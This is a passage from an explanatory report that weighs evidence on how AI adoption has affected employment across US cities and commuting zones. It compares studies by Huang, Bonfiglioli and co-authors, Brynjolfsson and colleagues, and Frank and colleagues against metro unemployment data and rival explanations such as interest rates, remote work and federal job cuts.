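Huang compared 722 US commuting zones between 2010 and 2021. The study counts five technologies as AI, namely machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and driverless vehicles like those that move goods around warehouses. A government survey gave the share of firms in each industry that used each technology in 2021. Huang averaged the five shares for each industry and combined the averages with each industry's share of local jobs, using the shift-share method.

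Few firms had adopted AI by then. Average adoption was only 6 per cent even in the leading industry, data processing and hosting. Computer systems design and publishing came next, and some manufacturing industries, such as machinery and electronics, also ranked high. Exposed zones included San Francisco, Seattle, Boston, Washington and New York. Cities with much non-routine mental work were therefore already among the most exposed before generative AI.

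An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the share of working-age people with a job by 0.98 percentage points relative to other zones. It also lowered annual wages by 2.3 per cent, although this estimate is less certain. The estimated effect on hourly wages could be due to chance.

The employment result held when Huang ended the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic, or left out the most exposed 1 per cent of zones. Exposed zones also did worse on the number of people in work, after adjusting for population growth, so newcomers arriving faster than jobs doesn't fully explain the lower employment rate.

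The table splits the effect by sector, converting Huang's estimates to an increase of one standard deviation in exposure.

| Sector | Change in the share of working-age people employed there (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing and mining | −0.67 |
| Low-skill services | −0.69 |
| High-skill services | +0.12 |
| Construction | +0.14 |
| Agriculture | +0.12 |
| All sectors | −0.98 |

Of the three gains, only the one in agriculture is statistically distinguishable from zero. "Low-skill services" is a loose label, because it covers the information industry, which includes data processing, as well as shops, restaurants and transport.

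About two-thirds of the loss was in middle-skill occupations, such as office, sales, production and repair work. Employment fell by about 1.3 points among people with only a high school diploma and 0.8 points among those with some college. Among people with a bachelor's degree it fell by less than 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. People aged 16 to 25 had the largest loss of any age group, at 1.5 points, and men lost more than women.

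These results partly support the claim about cities. Graduates kept their jobs, so a city with more of them should have lost fewer jobs from the same exposure. But many exposed places had plenty of graduates, and employment there still fell relative to other places because non-graduates lost work. Huang adjusts for each zone's initial shares of graduates and routine jobs, but doesn't estimate whether AI reduced employment less where there were more graduates. The study therefore meets test (b) but not test (c).

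#### Why the national effect could still be positive

Huang also built a model to estimate what AI did to the country as a whole. In the model, a firm pays an upfront cost to adopt AI and can then do some tasks more cheaply:

cost saving = 1 − (cost of a task with AI / cost of the task with a worker)

If a task costs $100 with a worker and $73 with AI, the saving is 27 per cent. The worker loses the task however large the saving is. A large saving also lowers prices and raises incomes, so people spend more on things that still need workers, but a small one hardly lowers prices and so creates little new demand for labour elsewhere.

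Some of these gains reach every commuting zone, so a comparison between zones misses them. Suppose two zones have the same population. AI displaces 1 per cent of residents from work in one and 0.2 per cent in the other, while higher national income creates jobs for 0.8 per cent of residents in both. Employment falls by 0.2 percentage points in the more exposed zone and rises by 0.6 in the other. The comparison shows a loss of 0.8 points in the more exposed zone relative to the other, although employment across the two zones has risen by 0.2 points.

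The model predicts that one more AI-adopting firm per thousand would raise the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points if the cost saving is 27 per cent. For cost savings below 30 per cent, the predicted effect ranges from a fall of 0.20 points to a rise of 0.15. Whether national employment rises or falls therefore depends on the size of the cost saving, which nobody has measured well.

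The model also assumes that workers can't move between zones and that goods travel between them at no cost. The first assumption matters because Faber and colleagues found that robots caused population to fall in the places they affected.

### Counting AI specialists instead of AI users

Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs* summarises a similar study by Bonfiglioli, Crinò, Gancia and Papadakis, which covers 2000 to 2020. They reasoned that firms need specialists to use AI, so they measured adoption by how much the share of local jobs in AI-related occupations, such as data scientist, had grown. By this measure, AI spread fastest in places like Boston, Seattle and Silicon Valley, and in newer technology centres such as Boulder and Salt Lake City.

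A boom in a city could increase both its number of data scientists and its total employment, so Bonfiglioli and co-authors used a shift-share measure based on the national growth of AI-related jobs in each industry. They found that AI lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points, compared with a hypothetical zone that adopted no AI. Huang's 0.98 points is the gap between two zones that differ by one standard deviation in exposure, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

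Losses were larger in services than in manufacturing and affected many occupations. Employment grew only in the best-paid tenth of jobs and in jobs that require a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Huang found no clear gain or loss in scientific and technical occupations.

Huang points out that the 19 occupations Bonfiglioli and co-authors used to count specialists are essentially all computer and mathematical jobs, many of which have little to do with AI. The firms that build AI may also be in different places from those that use it. For example, a bank in Ohio could replace clerks with software written in Seattle, and the count of specialists would rise only in Seattle.

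The two studies measure adoption differently, but both find that total employment fell in exposed places while the most technical jobs were safe. Neither can show whether those jobs are still safe now that language models write code.

### Unemployment in US cities since 2022

Official unemployment rates cover the period since ChatGPT's release. The rates in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rates for Large Metropolitan Areas, Annual Averages*. The 2025 averages cover only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting October data.

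| Metro area | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.3% | +1.5 |
| San Francisco | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% | +1.4 |
| Washington | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% | +1.0 |
| Seattle | 3.8% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.6% | +0.8 |
| Austin | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| Raleigh | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% | +0.1 |
| Las Vegas | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.0 |
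| Detroit | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.0% | +1.1 |
| Fresno | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.4% | +1.9 |
| United States | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.3% | +0.7 |

In 2022, unemployment in San Jose was 0.8 percentage points below the national rate. By 2025 it matched the national rate, and San Francisco had gone from 0.6 points below to 0.1 above. Washington's rate was still below the national rate, but by less than in 2022. San Jose, Seattle, Washington, San Francisco and Austin are the five most exposed metros in Indeed's ranking, and their unemployment rates rose by 1.0 points on average, compared with 0.7 nationally.

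But other cities don't fit this pattern. Austin and Raleigh, which also have many technical workers, did better than the country as a whole. Unemployment rose by more than one percentage point in Detroit and by nearly two in Fresno, a farming centre. In Cleveland, an old industrial city, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent.

San Jose's increase also looks less unusual compared with increases in other Californian cities. Unemployment rose by 1.3 points in the Riverside area, which is known for its warehouses, and by 1.2 points in both San Diego and Sacramento. Something that affected the whole state may therefore explain much of San Jose's increase.

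The timing doesn't fit well with AI being the only cause. More than half of San Jose's increase had happened by 2023, when generative AI was new to most employers, and the rate rose by only 0.1 points in 2025, when the technology was much better. Employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but the figures can't show this.

The unemployment rates leave out people who moved away or stopped looking for work. They also group residents of all occupations together, so they don't show whether San Jose's newly unemployed were programmers, clerks or cooks.

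#### Figures for 2026

In the year to June 2026, unemployment fell in 27 of the 56 largest metros and rose in 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026). The June rate was 3.1 per cent in Raleigh, 4.1 in Washington and 7.7 in Fresno. Monthly rates vary with the season, so these aren't directly comparable with the annual averages above.

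Job counts show a much larger change in Washington. The metro lost 100,500 jobs, or 3.0 per cent, in the year to May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment up in 8 metro areas, down in 4* (2026). Portland, Oregon, lost 2.8 per cent. The other two metros with recorded losses were Bloomington, Indiana, and Ames, Iowa, both college towns. Two towns are too few to establish a pattern, but their losses show that a university doesn't guarantee stable employment.

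Unemployment has also risen a little in many other kinds of places. *Unemployment Woes Spreading Across Urban and Rural America* (Chinni, 2026) reports that county unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points higher in January 2026 than a year earlier. It had risen in 12 of the analysis's 15 community types, including well-educated ones.

### Educated cities and educated workers

In 2026 the economist Gad Levanon found that unemployment had become more associated with college attainment across US metros. Because the finding compares metros rather than individuals, it doesn't establish whether college graduates themselves had become more likely to be unemployed.

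College graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than anyone else. In early 2026 their unemployment rate was about 2.8 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for people without a high school diploma, according to Fortune (2026). The gap has narrowed since 2006, when the rates were 2.2 and 6.9 per cent.

A small rise in graduate unemployment can shrink an educated city's advantage in overall unemployment, even if graduates remain much less likely than other workers to be unemployed. Suppose graduates make up 60 per cent of the workforce in one city and 30 per cent in another. In both cities, 2 per cent of graduates and 5 per cent of other workers are unemployed, so the overall rates are 3.2 and 4.1 per cent. If the graduate rate rises to 3 per cent in both cities and the rate for other workers stays the same, the overall rates become 3.8 and 4.4 per cent. The first city's advantage shrinks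 by a third, from 0.9 percentage points to 0.6.

The same change in a city's figures could come from its other residents. If well-paid programmers lose their jobs or worry about losing them, they may eat out less, and restaurants may lay off waiters. Researchers need data on individual workers or occupations to learn which workers are affected, and most of these data are national.

### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

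The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, and tracks employment by age within each group.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, compared with about 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the least exposed jobs. This is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

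Total employment in the same firms grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in unemployment data. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young people, because workers take longer to find a job rather than because they lose jobs faster.

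If generative AI mainly reduces hiring, large cities lose some of the advantage of having many openings for displaced workers, even where employers lay off almost no one.

California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the results suggest that college-educated exposed workers there have had higher layoff rates.

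#### Replacing workers or helping them

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Among the youngest workers, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Using AI to help people work had no clear effect on employment among the youngest workers and was associated with slightly faster growth among those over 40.

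Two cities with the same exposure score could therefore have different results, depending on how their employers use AI.

Experience also seems to protect some workers more than others. In occupations where few workers have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers up to age 30. A city with many office clerks may therefore have a wider group of vulnerable workers than one with many engineers.

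#### How much this could change a city's employment

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a shortfall in their jobs has a limited effect on any city's total employment. Suppose they are 10 per cent of the workforce in two cities, and 70 per cent of them have exposed jobs in one city and 45 per cent in the other. A 19 per cent shortfall in those exposed jobs would reduce total employment by 1.3 per cent in the first city (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.19) and by about 0.9 per cent in the second. The difference is less than half a percentage point, and some of the young people affected would find other work or stay in education.

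This is too small to account for most of San Jose's 1.5-point rise in unemployment. It could grow if employers keep hiring fewer young people, since fewer people would then go on to become experienced workers.

#### Doubts about the size of the gap

The ADP firms are larger than the national average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed. In the survey, it fell by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

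Other government records support the general pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found fewer early-career hires in industries more exposed to AI, and this held in most sectors. Hiring fell right after ChatGPT's release, including hiring to replace people who had left. But Tucker also found signs that some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Education also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs halved, from 18 points to 9. The 18-point estimate is better if a high share of graduates mostly indicates work that AI can do, while the 9-point estimate is better if young graduates were having trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The same ambiguity applies to cities,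 because those with the most graduates are usually the most exposed.

Surveys show no sudden rise in unemployment among recent college graduates in 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that their unemployment rate in June, July and August, when many graduates enter the job market, did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

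By November, the unemployment rate for recent graduates had fallen to 5.2 per cent, according to the latest New York Fed figures reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. But 42.5 per cent of recent graduates worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. A graduate who works in a café because no firm is hiring junior analysts isn't counted as unemployed, so both sets of figures could understate the damage.

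### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Frank, who led the 2018 study of city risk scores, has since argued that AI may not be the main cause of these problems. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims from each US state between 2015 and October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups would be claiming benefits.

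This risk is normally 20 to 80 per cent lower in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and in some later quarters it disappeared. After the release, the risk in exposed jobs levelled off instead of rising faster.

New graduates often can't claim benefits, so the team also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in exposed jobs, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models can handle had shorter job searches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made their skills worthless.

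Contrary to the national pattern, the risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California, home to San Jose and San Francisco, and Washington, home to Seattle. Frank and co-authors acknowledge that timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI there. But technology firms in these places had other reasons to cut jobs, so the timing doesn't establish that AI contributed.

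#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. In the 2026 study by Frank and colleagues, the usual advantage of exposed occupations shrank as rates rose. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included interest rates.

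Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion: when they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs barely changed. But they note that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may therefore miss the effect of higher rates on software firms that depend on investors.

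Their stronger argument is that the decline went beyond a return to normal. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. By November 2022, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level, but the gap kept widening until mid-2026, even after interest rates had started to fall.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Unemployment insurance claims mostly cover people who have lost a job, while the payroll data show that firms are hiring fewer young people. Higher interest rates could have caused much of the early deterioration, and AI could have added to the later fall in hiring. Neither study can show how much interest rates and AI each contributed.

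### Other explanations for weak knowledge cities

The effects of remote work are hard to separate from those of AI because many occupations are suited to both. The New York Fed considers remote work a driving force behind the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026). One possible reason is that beginners are harder to train remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

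In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduced the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs only from 18 points to 15. Employment was also weaker in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found that it explained much more.

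Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Advertisements for software developers fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, when much of the rise in unemployment in San Jose and San Francisco also took place. The national decline for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so the slump in technology hiring isn't its only cause. But San Jose depends on these firms far more than the average city does, so the slump could still explain much of the rise in unemployment there, even if it hardly affects the national result.

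Federal job cuts are a more obvious explanation than AI for the rise in Washington's unemployment rate. The rate fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and most of the increase since then came in 2025, when the federal government was cutting its workforce. Job losses by May 2026 were steepest in the part of the metro area that includes the capital, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in the Virginia suburbs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). AI may have added to these losses, but Washington is a poor example of its effects.

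Evidence from Texas casts some doubt on the idea that AI use by itself raises a city's unemployment. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. Yet the unemployment rate in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, less than the national rate did. The state's economy was also growing for other reasons, which could have hidden some job losses to AI.

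Smith (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, nevertheless concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. The effect seems small so far. Courier Texas reports that the bank's figure for young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell from about 16.4 per cent in 2022 to 15.5 per cent in 2025, and that the bank doesn't regard this as widespread displacement.

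Demand for office workers may also be recovering. US job openings rose by 731,000 in April 2026, mostly in professional and business services, according to Axios. But the hiring rate fell to 3.2 per cent in the same month, so the new openings may not yet have helped displaced workers.

### Local studies of generative AI

Few researchers have compared employment across places since ChatGPT's release. One team scored every US county's exposure to AI based on its mix of occupations and used government data to follow employment by age. In highly exposed urban counties, employment growth among younger workers weakened after 2022 relative to growth among older workers. There was no similar change in rural counties as a whole.

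This fits the national evidence and suggests that the fall in hiring has been mostly in cities with a lot of exposed work. But urban counties differ from rural ones in many other ways, including remote work and the number of technology firms. The comparison is also between younger and older workers, so a county could show this pattern even if its total employment grew.

Evidence from other countries is thinner still. Researchers who compared firms in the United States and the European Union found that exposed jobs declined by similar amounts in both places, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. In Europe the declines were more closely linked to entry-level jobs, while in the United States they were concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations. The similar size of the declines suggests that American causes, such as federal job cuts, do not explain everything.

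*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) examines differences within one city. The researchers used five language models to rate how far generative AI could affect each of 1,605 occupations, and averaged 25 ratings for each. The models' ratings were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.86, and human experts agreed with 89 per cent of a sample of 100.

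These checks show only that the ratings are consistent, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The ratings also measure exposure, not job losses in Beijing.

Test (c) is also harder to carry out for generative AI than it was for robots. Analysts' work is exposed to generative AI, so cities with more non-routine mental work nearly always have more exposure too. A fair test would compare cities that are equally exposed through different kinds of work, such as a state capital with many clerks and a technology centre with many programmers. It would also need to follow employment in both for long enough to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, the technology cycle and government cuts.
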